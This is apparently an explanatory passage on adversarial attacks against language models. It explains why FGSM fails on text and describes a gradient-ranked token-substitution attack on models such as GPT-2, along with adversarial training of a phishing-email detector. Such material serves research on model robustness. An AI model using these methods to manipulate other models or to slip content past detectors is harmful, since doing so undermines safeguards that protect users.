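FGSM can't be applied directly to text, because an attacker can replace a word but can't change it by 8/255. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. FGSM can change the embedding, but the result usually doesn't belong to any token. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). A step of 0.1 might move "cat" to (0.9, 0.1), which is still closest to "cat". A much larger step could reach another token, but *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) notes that converting altered embeddings back into tokens tends to produce unnatural text that has lost its meaning.

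The gradient can still suggest which replacements to try. If a token has the embedding $e$, a candidate has the embedding $e_t$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$, the linear approximation predicts that the replacement raises the loss by

$$g \cdot (e_t - e).$$

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses this estimate to attack language models such as GPT-2. At each chosen position, the attack ranks the whole vocabulary, keeps the top 50 tokens and runs the model on candidates from this list to find the best one. These runs are necessary because changing a token is a large jump in the embedding space, where a linear approximation may be poor. The paper also replaces the same tokens with random ones to measure how much the gradient contributed.

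A one-step attack on the embeddings alone can be enough for training. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) trains its detector on embeddings shifted by 0.01 along the normalised gradient, the L2 version of the step. The shifted embeddings don't have to match any words to be used in training. But because they may not match any, an error on one doesn't show that an attacker could write an email that causes it.
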